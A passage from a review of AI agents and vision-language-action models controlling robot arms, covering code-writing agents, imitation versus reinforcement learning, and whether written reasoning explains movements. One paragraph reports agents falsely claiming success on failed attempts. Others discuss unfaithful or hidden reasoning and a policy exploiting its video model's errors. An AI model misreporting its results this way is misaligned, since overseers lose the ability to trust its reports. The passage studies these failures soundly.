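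In one attempt at assembling parts, a tube fell over each time the gripper released it. Without a rule written in advance for this problem, the agent changed its grasp, picking up the tube at a 15° tilt so that it could lower it upright, and then checked that the tube was still standing. For the next step, it enlarged a camera image to line up a pin with its hole and lowered the pin gradually.

With GPT-6 Astra, the agent succeeded in at least 80% of attempts in seven of eight task configurations. The times and costs are averages over successful attempts:

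| Task | Successes | Time | Cost | Accelerated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble four pairs of parts | 8/10 | 37.2 min | $16.62 | 5/5, 7.6 min, $3.82 |
| Build a pyramid of blocks | 10/10 | 21.6 min | $11.69 | 5/5, 10.0 min, $4.19 |
| Build two towers | 10/10 | 20.6 min | $9.92 | 5/5, 6.6 min, $2.82 |
| Build a six-block tower | 9/10 | 28.2 min | $14.93 | Not tested |
| Turn six dice to a given number | 10/10 | 37.9 min | $21.07 | 5/5, 17.1 min, $7.52 |
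| Throw an object at a target | 9/10 | 11.1 min | $8.24 | 4/5, 3.6 min, $1.69 |
| Fold a towel, one fold at a time | 5/5 | 50.8 min | $24.14 | Not tested |
| Fold a towel, both ends at once | 3/5 | 21.4 min | $7.46 | Not tested |

The agent is slow mainly because planning and reasoning take so long. In one 48.6-minute assembly run, they took 68% of the time, while robot movements took 24%. The accelerated version groups several actions into one request and returns control to the agent only when a measurement fails or a movement goes wrong.

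A call to a language model takes far longer than a throw, so the agent can't correct the arm in mid-swing. It has to write code that opens the gripper at the right moment, then adjust the code after seeing where the object lands. This works for a throw that the robot can repeat, but not for a racing drone, which can't wait for new code.

The results also depend on the model. On a simpler task with two pairs of parts, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in all five attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 in three and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna in none. Training can help weaker models. Jia and colleagues collected 5,658 successful simulated runs by Astra and trained Qwen3.6, a much smaller open model, to imitate them. Qwen3.6's success rate on one simulated benchmark rose from 0.8% to 57.5%, compared with 70.6% for Astra.

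Jia and colleagues did not run a trained VLA or an RL policy on their real tasks. Folding a towel without any task-specific training is impressive, but their results don't show whether a trained policy would fold it more reliably. A trained policy would almost certainly take less than 50 minutes to fold it.

### Does fixing the program make it weaker?

Jia and colleagues compared their agent with *ASPIRE* and *GaP*, using GPT-6 Astra for all three. They rebuilt the tasks in a simulator, where the two older systems prepared their programs. *ASPIRE* could also debug its programs on the real robot before the final test, but neither older system could change its program during the test.

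| Task | GaP, simulation | GaP, real | ASPIRE, simulation | ASPIRE, real | Agent as Policy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of parts | 8/25 | 0/5 | 25/25 | 2/5 | 5/5 |
| Four pairs of parts | 1/25 | 0/10 | 20/25 | 0/10 | 8/10 |
| Pyramid | 3/25 | 0/10 | 25/25 | 1/10 | 10/10 |

On the real robot, the fixed programs, which people could read in advance, succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts, while the agent succeeded in 23 of 25.

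The result for *GaP* isn't good evidence about fixed programs, because its graphs had mostly failed in simulation before anyone tried them on the robot. Jia and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the joint-angle solver and to errors in recognizing objects. *ASPIRE* is a better test because its programs succeeded in 70 of 75 simulated trials. They then succeeded in only 3 of 25 real ones, so they probably had the right steps but couldn't cope with real parts in new positions. The agent also had up to two hours for each attempt and could recover from several mistakes, while a successful run of the *ASPIRE* program for two pairs of parts took about three minutes.

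The older systems did much better in their own papers. *GaP*'s fixed graphs fetched the right grocery item in 25 of 25 real attempts, packed 28 of 30 items, and made popcorn on a portable stove in 18 of 20 attempts. They also inserted USB-C plugs in 121 of 130 attempts. But small failures add up over a long task. When the robot had to fill seven ports in ascending order, it made 32 of 35 insertions but completed only two of five sequences.

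Lu and colleagues tested fixed programs on a two-armed robot of the same make that Jia and colleagues used. The agent wrote the programs with the help of notes from simulated tasks. They put a bowl on a plate in 20 of 20 attempts, lifted a can in 19 of 20, and opened and pushed a drawer in 11 of 20. So fixed programs can work on real robots, but these tasks need less precision than fitting parts together, and even so, the programs failed in nearly half of the drawer attempts.

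Both papers and the comparison by Jia and colleagues come from the developers of the systems they test. Each group chose tasks that suited its design. Chen and colleagues focused on repeated tasks in a known workspace, and Jia and colleagues skipped ordinary picking and placing because it was too easy for their agent.

Naouali and colleagues tested how much it helps to rewrite a robot's program during an attempt. GPT-5.5 wrote a function to control a simulated arm, and the system either kept that function for the whole attempt or requested a new one every 50 steps. The tasks, robot functions and exact object positions were the same in both conditions. The system succeeded on 20 of 57 tasks with rewriting and 2 without it. With rewriting, the robot missed at least one grasp in 55 of 75 recorded attempts, and it later lifted the object in 15 of those 55.

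The overall difference is clear, but the paper overstates it by claiming that the confidence intervals don't overlap in any of its three groups of tasks. For picking up objects, the counts are 6 of 10 and 1 of 10, and their confidence intervals overlap. The published prompt also tells the language model to write only the next phase of the task. If the version without rewriting received the same instruction, it started with a serious disadvantage.

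That version also couldn't debug its function before the test, so it is closer to the single-program tests in *CaP-X* than to *ASPIRE*. An engineer can find a program's mistakes in practice runs or leave the agent to find them during the task. Practice runs work well if their layouts resemble the real ones, which explains how a fixed program can succeed 99% of the time in the simulator used for practice. If something happens that didn't occur in practice, such as a tube tipping over, a fixed program can respond only if someone has already written code for it.

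Fixed programs are cheaper to reuse because running them needs no further calls to the coding model. Preparing *ASPIRE*'s program for two pairs of parts cost $18.90, while Jia and colleagues' agent cost $4.47 for each success. If the fixed program were reliable, it would be cheaper overall from the fifth run onwards. A readable program is therefore attractive for a factory that repeats a task thousands of times, provided that rehearsal can make it reliable enough.

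### Reading a policy that keeps changing

Jia and colleagues write their agent's policy as

u_k ~ π_θ(· | g, I, H_k, W_k),

where u_k is the agent's next tool call, g is the task, I is the description of the robot's functions, H_k is the conversation so far, and W_k is the set of files that the agent has saved. The symbol θ stands for the language model's weights. To predict what the robot will do later in the task, a person would have to predict what the language model will write. The model is therefore part of the policy, and the policy is as opaque as the model.

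People can still read each program before it runs. Naouali and colleagues' system writes about ten short programs per attempt, and a human could approve them one by one. But as with model predictive control, the next step may follow a different plan. A reviewer could stop a dangerous movement but might not notice that a series of harmless-looking steps was leading to the wrong result.

The programs often include explanatory comments. After one missed grasp, the language model wrote in a comment that the earlier program had closed the gripper before the hand was low enough, and with the new program the robot reached lower. The number that sets the height is a faithful explanation of the movement, but the comment is only stated reasoning, and it takes a separate test to find out whether it is faithful.

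Agents don't always report their own success reliably either. Lyu and colleagues used a hidden program to check the final result of each attempt, then compared it with the agent's report. Claude Opus 5 reported success in 13 of its 38 failed attempts with the better supporting software, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3 of its 20 failures. A robot controlled by such an agent therefore needs an independent check, such as a sensor or a person.

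Engineers can also set readable limits on a policy that people can't read. In the system by Jia and colleagues, a separate controller keeps the arm within a fixed workspace and fixed motion limits, whatever code the agent writes. A person can inspect those limits before the robot starts, but they can't stop the arm from picking up the wrong part.

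## Can imitation match reinforcement learning on hard manipulation tasks?

Most robots that take instructions in words have learned mainly by imitating people, including the VLAs that often failed when someone moved the objects. On some precise tasks, robots trained by imitation succeed about as often as those trained by reinforcement learning (RL), particularly if people correct their mistakes during training. RL usually produces faster robots and, on the hardest tasks, more reliable ones. Most of this evidence comes from groups that develop RL methods, and they rarely gave imitation an equal amount of extra data.

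### How small errors add up

A robot that receives 50 commands a second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance of an error-free run is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In practice the errors aren't independent, because a robot that has knocked a cup sideways is in a situation that no demonstration covered, so it is more likely to make another error.

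Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much reward this can cost, according to Foster, Block and Misra (2024) in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Suppose a task has H steps, each worth at most 1 point. In the states that the demonstrator visits, the copy chooses a different action with an average probability of ε per step. The chance that a run contains any such difference is then at most εH. A run that goes wrong loses at most H points, so

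J(demonstrator) − J(copy) ≤ εH².

With H = 1,000 and ε = 0.01%, the copy makes an error in about one run in ten, and it could lose up to 100 of its 1,000 points on average. Ross and Bagnell found tasks with only three states where the loss grows this fast.

DAgger, the training loop behind several of the copied decision trees, improves on this by letting the copy act and asking the demonstrator what to do in the states the copy reaches. If a single mistake never lowers the score by more than μ points, the total loss is at most about μεH, where ε is now the error rate in the states the copy visits. With μ = 5, the same error rate gives a bound of half a point instead of 100. But μ can be as large as H if a mistake is irreversible, such as dropping an egg, and then the corrections don't improve the bound.

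Foster and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning can do better than the older bound suggests. With n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, the copy's expected loss is at most on the order of

R log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward. If the robot earns 1 point for finishing the task and nothing otherwise, R = 1, and the number of steps disappears from the bound. If every step can earn a point, R = H, and the loss grows in proportion to H, as it does with DAgger when mistakes are easy to recover from.

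This result assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, that one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly, and that the policy applies the same rule at every step. Foster and colleagues tested it by copying RL-trained experts on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the loss did not grow with the length of the run. People are harder to copy than a trained network because they hesitate, change their minds and react to things the robot's cameras can't see. For demonstrators who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues show that if every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can grow with H². They also think interactive corrections probably help in practice, for reasons the current theory is too coarse to capture.

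Robot arms raise a further problem because their commands are continuous, so a copy never reproduces a joint angle exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these small deviations can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the robot's physics would make them fade by themselves. Suppose a deviation would halve at each step without any response from the copy. The demonstrations contain hardly any deviations, so they don't show how to respond to one, and the copy might respond by adding 60% of the deviation back. The deviation then grows by 10% per step, and after 100 steps it is nearly 14,000 times as large. The proof covers smooth policies that choose a single action from the current state. Policies that have memory, use randomness or learn from more varied demonstrations may avoid this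 growth.

Modern VLAs also make fewer decisions. π0.6, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, predicts 50 commands at a time and may carry out the first 20 before it looks again, so 1,000 steps can take only 50 decisions. If each decision still had a 0.1% chance of error, 95% of runs would be error-free, although a longer movement leaves more room for error. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes such chunks of commands as one of two critical ingredients in the success of imitation. The other is being able to represent several good movements, so that the robot doesn't average them into a bad one.

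### Why a copy rarely beats its demonstrator

The bounds limit how much worse a copy can perform than its demonstrator, but they give no reason to expect it to do better. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to match the recorded actions, including pauses and fumbles. The recorded performance may also be well below what people can do with their own hands. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) cites evidence that an unfamiliar remote-control device makes ordinary people four to seven times slower at everyday tasks.

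A policy trained by imitation can still outperform its average demonstrator. If ten operators each fumble at a different moment, the most common action at any moment is a good one. Engineers can also delete the worst recordings. But if every operator pauses before plugging in a cable, the policy will probably pause too. Reinforcement learning with a reward for finishing early makes the pause less likely, because attempts without it get a higher return.

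### Practice on real robots

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called HIL-SERL that learns directly on the robot. Its tasks include flipping an object in a pan, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, and assembling a timing belt, a car dashboard and parts of a computer. Some of them need two arms. Training works as follows:

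1. People record 20 to 30 demonstrations and train a classifier to recognise success from camera images.
2. The robot attempts the task and receives a reward only if the classifier detects success.
3. A person can take over with a hand controller when the robot gets into trouble, and the system stores these corrections.
4. The RL algorithm learns from equal amounts of demonstration data and new experience, then sends an updated policy to the robot.

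After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, HIL-SERL's policies succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks. On average, their success rate was about twice that of imitation-trained policies (101% higher), and they were 1.8 times as fast. If failed attempts take about as long as successful ones, that is roughly 3.6 times as many successful completions per hour. HIL-SERL's visual network had already learned from ordinary photographs, but its control network learned from the demonstrations, corrections and trials, without starting from an imitation-trained policy.

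Physical Intelligence applied RL to a whole VLA using a method called RECAP, described in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026). The robot loses one point for each step it takes and many more if it fails. A second network, the value function, estimates how many steps remain as the task proceeds. Suppose it estimates 100 steps, and ten steps later it estimates 85. The robot has made 15 steps' worth of progress in ten, so its actions have an advantage of +5. If the estimate had risen to 105, the advantage would be −15.

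RECAP labels each recorded action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, and gives the VLA this label as an extra input during training. During deployment, the VLA always receives the positive label. Suppose 20% of the recorded grasps are quick and the rest are hesitant, and RECAP labels 90% of the quick grasps but only 30% of the hesitant ones positive. Quick grasps then make up 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24) = 43% of the positive examples, so the robot should grasp quickly about twice as often as it would if it copied every recorded grasp.

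Each update looks a lot like imitation because the VLA learns to predict recorded actions. But the recordings include the robot's own attempts, and the labels depend on how well those attempts went. New behavior comes only from randomness in the policy and from human corrections, a limitation that Amin and colleagues acknowledge.

They tested RECAP on a two-armed robot. The preprint, *π∗0.6* (2025), gives the time limits: 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt or shorts, 500 for a button-up shirt, 200 for a double espresso and 600 for a cardboard box. On the button-up shirt and the espresso, throughput more than doubled compared with the same model before practice, and failures fell by about half. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the button-up shirt. Each round of practice used this much data:

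| Task | Attempts in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 without human help | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Assemble boxes | 600 without help, 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled, after an initial drop |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 without help | 97% success |

The last task began with the shirt in a position where the earlier policy often folded it wrongly, so the result shows that practice can remove a particular mistake without new demonstrations. A round of training took about 200 hours of processing on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Amin and colleagues report that the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, which suggests that the improvement lasts beyond short tests.

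Retraining a whole VLA is expensive, so Xu and colleagues left theirs unchanged and trained a much smaller network to adjust its movements. They first gave π0.6 between one and ten hours of demonstrations for each task. They then compressed its internal signals into a short list of numbers, the "RL token", which the small network receives along with the VLA's proposed movement. The training objective balances expected success against distance from the proposal:

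maximise Q(s, a) − β‖a − ã‖²,

where Q is the estimated return, ã is the VLA's proposal and a is the movement the robot actually makes. A large β keeps the robot close to what it learned by imitation.

The four tasks were driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable, and plugging in a charger. Xu and colleagues had the robot practise the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of each task for 400 to 1,000 attempts, producing 15 minutes to five hours of data. They tested each policy on that part of the task in 50 attempts. Success at driving the screw rose from 20% to 65%. The original VLA was already fairly reliable with the cable and the charger, and the main gain there was a two- to threefold increase in speed.

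Half of the RL policy's cable insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The original VLA tended to approach the socket, back away and try again. The RL policy pushed the plug straight in, and if the plug caught, it pressed and wiggled the plug until it slid into place. No demonstration included that wiggle, so the robot exceeded its demonstrators by finding a different technique.

Other methods differ mainly in how much of the VLA they change. ConRFT retrains the part that outputs actions. Policy Decorator adds a small correction to each action, but it has worked only in simulation and needs millions of steps. GR-RL, which laces shoes, first imitates selected recordings and then uses RL to choose the random noise from which the VLA generates its movements. In all of these methods, RL refines a policy that already has some ability at the task.

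### Practice in a predicted video

A robot can also practise without moving. *Achieve What You Imagined* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to produce both a sequence of actions and a video of the expected outcome, and a second model to predict what those actions would actually do. During imitation training, the share of expected-outcome videos that showed a completed task rose from 18% to 50%, but the second model's predictions showed success only 6% to 13% of the time. The first model had learned what success looks like before it learned how to achieve it. This is also a reason not to treat its video as an explanation of its movements.

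Qiao and colleagues turned this gap into a reward. The policy earns more when the two videos agree and when the last predicted frame resembles a picture of the finished task. Only the actions can improve the reward, because both video models stay fixed. After this training, they tested the policy on a real arm:

| Task | Demonstrations | Before RL | After RL | π0.5, imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
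| Close a laptop | 40 | 22.0% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| Put the right colored duck in a basket | 200 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| Push a T-shaped block into position | 150 | 23.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% |
| Stack four cups | 100 | 33.3% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| **Average** | | **43.4%** | **75.1%** | **61.4%** |

Successful attempts also became 6% to 17% quicker on average. The improvement over the original policy is large and required no new data from the robot. The lead over π0.5 is less certain. The reported success counts imply that Qiao and colleagues' own policies had about 50, 60, 90 and 30 attempts, but π0.5's success rates on the laptop and cup tasks don't fit those totals, so it apparently had a different number. With so few attempts, a difference of 11 to 13 percentage points could easily be chance. π0.5 also beat the original policy by 18 points before RL, so RL might have improved it too, but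 Qiao and colleagues didn't try this.

Practice inside a video model can go wrong if the policy learns to exploit the model's errors. On the laptop task, the predicted success rate peaked after about ten updates and then fell, even though the reward kept rising. Qiao and colleagues suspect the policy had moved into situations that the video model predicts poorly.

### Did imitation get the same data?

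Extra practice gives a policy extra data, so an imitation-trained policy needs a similar opportunity if the comparison is to be about the training method. The studies varied a lot in what they provided:

| Comparison | Extra experience for RL | What the alternative received |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, imitation | One to 2.5 hours of robot training | The same amount of human demonstrations or corrections |
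| Amin and colleagues, policy before practice | Hundreds of attempts per round | No practice data |
| Amin and colleagues, weighted imitation | Hundreds of attempts per round | The same attempts |
| Xu and colleagues, DAgger on the Ethernet task | Robot attempts with corrections | The same corrections |
| Qiao and colleagues, π0.5 | Practice in predicted videos | The same demonstrations, no practice |

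Imitation was slower than reinforcement learning in the two tests with the most similar data. Weighted imitation, which copies all the recorded attempts but gives more weight to the better actions, achieved a reasonable success rate on T-shirts and shorts but was much slower than RECAP. On the Ethernet task, the VLA trained with DAgger succeeded about as often as the RL policy but was slower. We would expect this from the theory, because corrections show a robot how to recover from its errors but don't train it to go faster than the person correcting it.

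Amin and colleagues also tried RECAP with only the demonstrations and corrections, leaving out the attempts the robot had made alone. The policy got worse at folding T-shirts and shorts, but it also had less data to learn from. Their main comparison doesn't purely test imitation either, because the policy had already been trained with RL on recorded data before it practiced. They report that this starting point works better than ordinary imitation, so RL's full contribution is larger than the measured gain from practice.

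None of these studies tested what would happen if operators spent the same extra hours recording demonstrations. Five more hours of demonstrations might have raised the 20% success rate on the screw task considerably, though Xu and colleagues argue that good demonstrations of such precise movements are hard to collect. That is plausible when the operator has to align a screwdriver by remote control.

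The success rates in the tables also depend partly on speed. Most of the failures in assembling boxes happened because the robot ran out of time, and a slow policy that would eventually finish counts as a failure. Part of RL's advantage in reliability may therefore be an advantage in speed. That matters in a factory, but people at home might be happy to wait another minute for a folded shirt.

### What imitation achieves and what practice costs

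Imitation alone handles some difficult tasks. Qiao and colleagues' policy put the right duck in the basket 95% of the time before any RL. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes RaC, which learns from human corrections how to recover from mistakes on long tasks. In its December 2025 post *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, Physical Intelligence reported solving several very difficult manipulation tasks by fine-tuning its latest model, but this is only weak evidence for imitation because fine-tuning can mean imitation or RL.

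The main argument for imitation is that it avoids trial and error on expensive hardware. QT-Opt, an early RL system for grasping, learned from more than 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). Xu and colleagues needed at most 1,000 attempts, but only because the VLA already produced roughly the right actions for each task. Removing the term that keeps the robot's actions close to the VLA's proposals hurt performance on the Ethernet task more than any other change they tried.

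HIL-SERL, which doesn't start from a VLA, failed on that task when Xu and colleagues ran it. They suggest it failed partly because their robot ran at 50 commands a second instead of 10 and because no boundary limited where the arm could explore. The method's earlier success was real, but it may depend on choices that suit a particular robot.

Exploration can also be dangerous. An RL policy may try almost any movement early in training, so Luo and colleagues used a low-level controller that limits how hard the arm can press against an object. This limit works for plugging in cables, but it would be less reassuring for a robot holding a knife near a person. In both Physical Intelligence studies, people still had to supervise training by judging whether attempts had succeeded and taking over when necessary. Amin and colleagues say people also still have to reset the scene between attempts.

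The imitation behind these results also required a lot of data. π∗0.6 began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. A few hours of RL can greatly improve a trained VLA, but this doesn't show that RL could replace the demonstrations.

### Can a readable structure make imitation easier?

RL training leaves a VLA as opaque as before. Restricting the policy to a structure that people can read could also improve imitation, because in the bound from Foster and colleagues the number of demonstrations needed is proportional to log|Π|, where Π is the set of candidate policies. This log is about 13.8 for a million policies and 6.9 for a thousand, so the smaller class needs half as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. The restriction helps only if the smaller class still contains a policy close to the demonstrator's.

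*InterPReT* tests this idea with people who mostly had little or no experience developing AI. The user types instructions such as "slow down before turns" and demonstrates the task with a game controller. A language model turns the instructions into a small program with named quantities, and standard imitation training adjusts the program's numbers to fit the demonstrations. For example, a program for keeping a steady speed might subtract the current speed from a desired speed of 60 and multiply the difference by 0.01, so at a speed of 40 it sets the gas pedal to 0.2. Training can change the 60 and the 0.01, but it can't make the pedal depend on something the program leaves out.

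The system also shows the user an English summary of the program. According to one summary, the car aimed for a speed of 25 near a sharp corner and 85 elsewhere, and it recognised corners by a quantity called "border". The participant, who couldn't write code, read this and replied that the car should accelerate to maximum speed when border was below 0.4. The next program contained that condition.

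Zhu and colleagues asked 34 people to teach a simulated racing car. Half used this system, and half trained an ordinary neural network from demonstrations alone. On the track where they had trained, the two groups' policies reached similar average speeds, 51.5 and 49.6. The first group used less demonstration data, with an average of 5,455 units against 9,699. These are presumably time steps, since nobody could have driven thousands of laps in the half hour or so that a session lasted. The structured policies did better when conditions changed:

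| Test | Advantage in average speed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |
| Unusual starting positions on the same track | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
| Random disturbances to the controls | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |

The intervals are wide, but all three favor the structured policies. The structure alone wasn't enough. The policy was worse when the language model wrote a program without the user's instructions, perhaps because the program's assumptions didn't match how that person drove. An ordinary network that received only the quantities mentioned in the instructions also did worse. However, both alternatives learned from demonstrations that people had recorded while teaching the full system. The participants might have recorded different demonstrations if they had seen another policy's mistakes.

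Zhu and colleagues did not compare their policies with RL. The car received its speed, heading and the shape of the road ahead as numbers instead of camera images. They expect the approach to work for tasks such as opening doors and sweeping, which are easy to describe in words. Driving a screw to within a fraction of a millimetre is much harder to describe, so the study provides little evidence about the tasks where RL has helped most.

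The structured policy also can't go beyond its demonstrations. If a user writes "go fast" but drives slowly, training treats the slow speed as fast. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding RL to overcome this limit.

The participants' expectations gave less support for readability. People who used the structured system rated their policies higher on the training track than the other group did. For new tracks, their average rating was 4.5, against 3.9 in the other group, a difference that could well be due to chance. Reading a summary of the factors their policy used didn't clearly help them predict that it would perform better on a new track.

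## Do language-conditioned robot policies explain what they do?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model can obey "put the mushroom in the pot" without giving its reasons in words. To let people see the steps between the instruction and the movement, developers usually have the model write out its reasoning before it moves. This often makes the robot more successful, but the written reasoning doesn't necessarily explain the robot's movements. When researchers edited the reasoning, some robots changed their movements to match and others hardly did.

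### What people can read

OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, outputs seven numbers at a time, which move and turn the gripper and open or close it. Each number takes one of 256 values. Someone reading them could tell that the gripper is about to move slightly to the left, but not whether it is heading for a mushroom or the spoon next to it.

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to write text before it acts. The text always has the same parts:

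1. The task in other words.
2. A plan for the whole task.
3. The subtask to do now, with a short reason.
4. The direction of the next movement, such as "move left".
5. The gripper's position in the camera image.
6. The names and positions of the objects in view.

The VLA learned to write explanations from text generated after the demonstrations, because nobody had recorded what the human demonstrators were thinking. A program computed the direction of each recorded movement, and other networks located the objects. Google's language model Gemini then wrote a plan and brief reasons that fitted what the robot had done.

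Another design splits the robot's policy in two. A planner breaks the task into steps and passes each step in words to a separate motor policy, as in *Hi Robot* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the Gemini planner can look up the itinerary and the weather forecast, choose suitable clothes, and tell the motor policy to pack the rain jacket. The motor policy can also write smaller steps for itself, down to "close the gripper".

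The motor policy takes the planner's message as its instruction, so the message affects what the robot does. If the robot packs a swimsuit by mistake, an engineer can read the message to see whether the planner or the motor policy was at fault. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes another benefit: the planner keeps the user's odd wording from reaching the motor policy. But the motor policy is still an opaque VLA.

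A plan can also be a picture. In *MolmoAct* (2025), a user can draw a path of up to four straight segments on the camera image, and the robot's gripper follows it. A line is less ambiguous than "go round the left side of the cup" and is easy to redraw, but it shows only the gripper's route across a flat image, not how far the gripper should be from the camera or how hard it should squeeze.

### Does reasoning make the robot better?

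In 2024, Zawalski and colleagues found that written reasoning greatly improved a robot policy's success rate. They ran 314 real-robot trials of each policy, many with unfamiliar objects or instructions. With the usual camera position, success rose from 44% for OpenVLA to 66% for the policy that wrote out its reasoning. With the camera in a new position, it rose from 30% to 64%. A version that reasoned only about subtasks scored 48% with either camera position, which means that much of the benefit came from the text about positions and movements.

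Reasoning didn't help with every task. From the usual camera position, success at putting the edible object in a bowl rose from 25% to 88%, but success at putting a mushroom in a tall cup fell from 80% to 30%. Each rate is for a single task with few trials.

It was also slow because the model had to generate about 350 tokens of text and action code for each decision instead of seven. In a small test, keeping the plan fixed for five steps made the robot 24% faster without reducing its success rate.

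In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several of the same researchers, then asked why reasoning helps. They trained some policies with reasoning but had them skip it when controlling the robot. They trained one policy on examples both with and without the reasoning text. Another first learned to write the text, then learned to move without it.

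| Policy | Simulated tasks | Real robot | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VLA | 67.4% | 50.5% | 3–4 |
| Writes reasoning before acting | 76.6% | 77.5% | 1–1.2 |
| Reasoning sometimes left out in training, always at run time | 76.4% | 60.4% | 3–4 |
| Learned reasoning first, then movement alone | 72.8% | 69.4% | 3–4 |

In simulation, a policy that wrote nothing kept almost all of the gain. On the real robot, the better of the two silent policies kept about 70% of it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks were repetitive enough for the network to memorise what the reasoning would have contained. With real objects, the silent policy that had sometimes trained without the text picked up the wrong thing or hit an obstacle more often. Meaningless filler text reduced success in simulation to about 64%, so the benefit didn't come simply from giving the network more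 computation. The slow policy ran on a faster chip than the others, so the true difference in speed is larger than the table shows.

Learning to write about the gripper and the objects seems to teach the network what to look for, so the text can improve a robot's performance without being the reason for any particular movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance, whether or not it is faithful. Higher success rates are evidence only that reasoning is functional.

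*TacitVLA* (2026) trains a model to write reasoning, but the part that produces movements doesn't receive the text from the current decision. The model succeeds as often as a version that reads its reasoning before acting, with up to 3.4 times less delay, and beats a version trained without reasoning by up to 17.1%. The current text therefore can't have caused the current movement, although on tasks that need memory, the model's notes about earlier subtasks do affect later decisions. Someone who sees sensible text alongside sensible movements might easily assume that the text produced the movements.

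Google DeepMind also reports a sizable improvement on tasks with many steps when its motor policy writes its thoughts before moving. The company says these thoughts make the robot much easier to interpret because people can read them and predict its next steps, but it offers only qualitative evidence for that claim.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Developers can avoid the delay by letting the network reason in lists of numbers instead of sentences. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) first trains the model to reason in words, then gradually moves the reasoning into its internal state until the model no longer writes anything.

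*Think Less, Act Early* (2026) compares three policies:

| Reasoning | Average delay | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 ms | 91.2% |
| Written, cut off to save time | 143 ms | 78.8% |
| Hidden | 144 ms | 98.3% |

The comparison puts written reasoning at a disadvantage, because the model had to stop before finishing its text. It still shows what developers gain by hiding the reasoning when a robot must decide about seven times a second.

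Hidden reasoning makes a robot's failures harder to understand. When a robot tested by Zawalski's group failed to pick up a screwdriver, its written reasoning showed that it had labeled a hammer as the screwdriver. With hidden reasoning, that mistake would be somewhere in a long list of numbers. *Think Less, Act Early* concedes that hidden reasoning is less directly interpretable and uses probes to examine it. A probe is a small model trained to predict something known, such as the distance to an object, from the network's internal numbers. The probes found information about geometry and progress through the task, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information to choose a movement.

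### Does the instruction matter?

A robot's actions may not be a response to its instructions, though people usually assume they are. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, including the lighting, the camera position and the wording of the instruction. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA succeeded 23.0% of the time and an improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, 79.5%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a newer VLA scored 83.9% with reworded instructions and 80.0% over all the changes, but warns that this doesn't demonstrate an understanding of every change in language.

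A policy that ignores its instructions still passes a test that only rewords them, because the task stays the same. The VLAs in *CaP-X* almost never succeeded when a new instruction asked for a different task.

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". The VLA π0, with a method for handling language that the paper introduces, still completed most of the tasks in three of LIBERO's four groups:

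| Group of tasks | What the instruction has to settle | Success with "do something" |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which object goes in the basket | 96.2% |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 79.0% |
| Long | Very little, because the scene gives the task away | 69.4% |
| Goal | Which of ten goals to pursue in the same scene | 5.4% |

The middle column, which describes what each group requires from language, comes from *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026). In the Object group, each of the ten tasks has its own scene, so a policy can recognise the task from the picture. In the Goal group, all ten tasks share one scene, so the policy has to use the instruction. High scores on the three groups other than Goal are poor evidence that a VLA is following instructions at all.

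The training data may contribute to this. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. If a kitchen scene nearly always comes with the same instruction, training does little to teach the network what the instruction means.

### Swapping the stove for cream cheese

Trinh and colleagues used the Goal tasks to test whether written reasoning affects a robot's movements. They chose DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion parameters that writes a short text before every group of ten simulated movements. For the task "turn on the stove", the text says where the stove and its knob are, where the arm is, and that the next step is to turn the knob. The test works as follows:

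1. A program replaces each object name in a text with a different one from a fixed list. "Turn on the stove" becomes "turn on the cream cheese box", and the rest of the sentence stays the same.
2. In one condition, the program changes only the reasoning. The instruction still mentions the stove.
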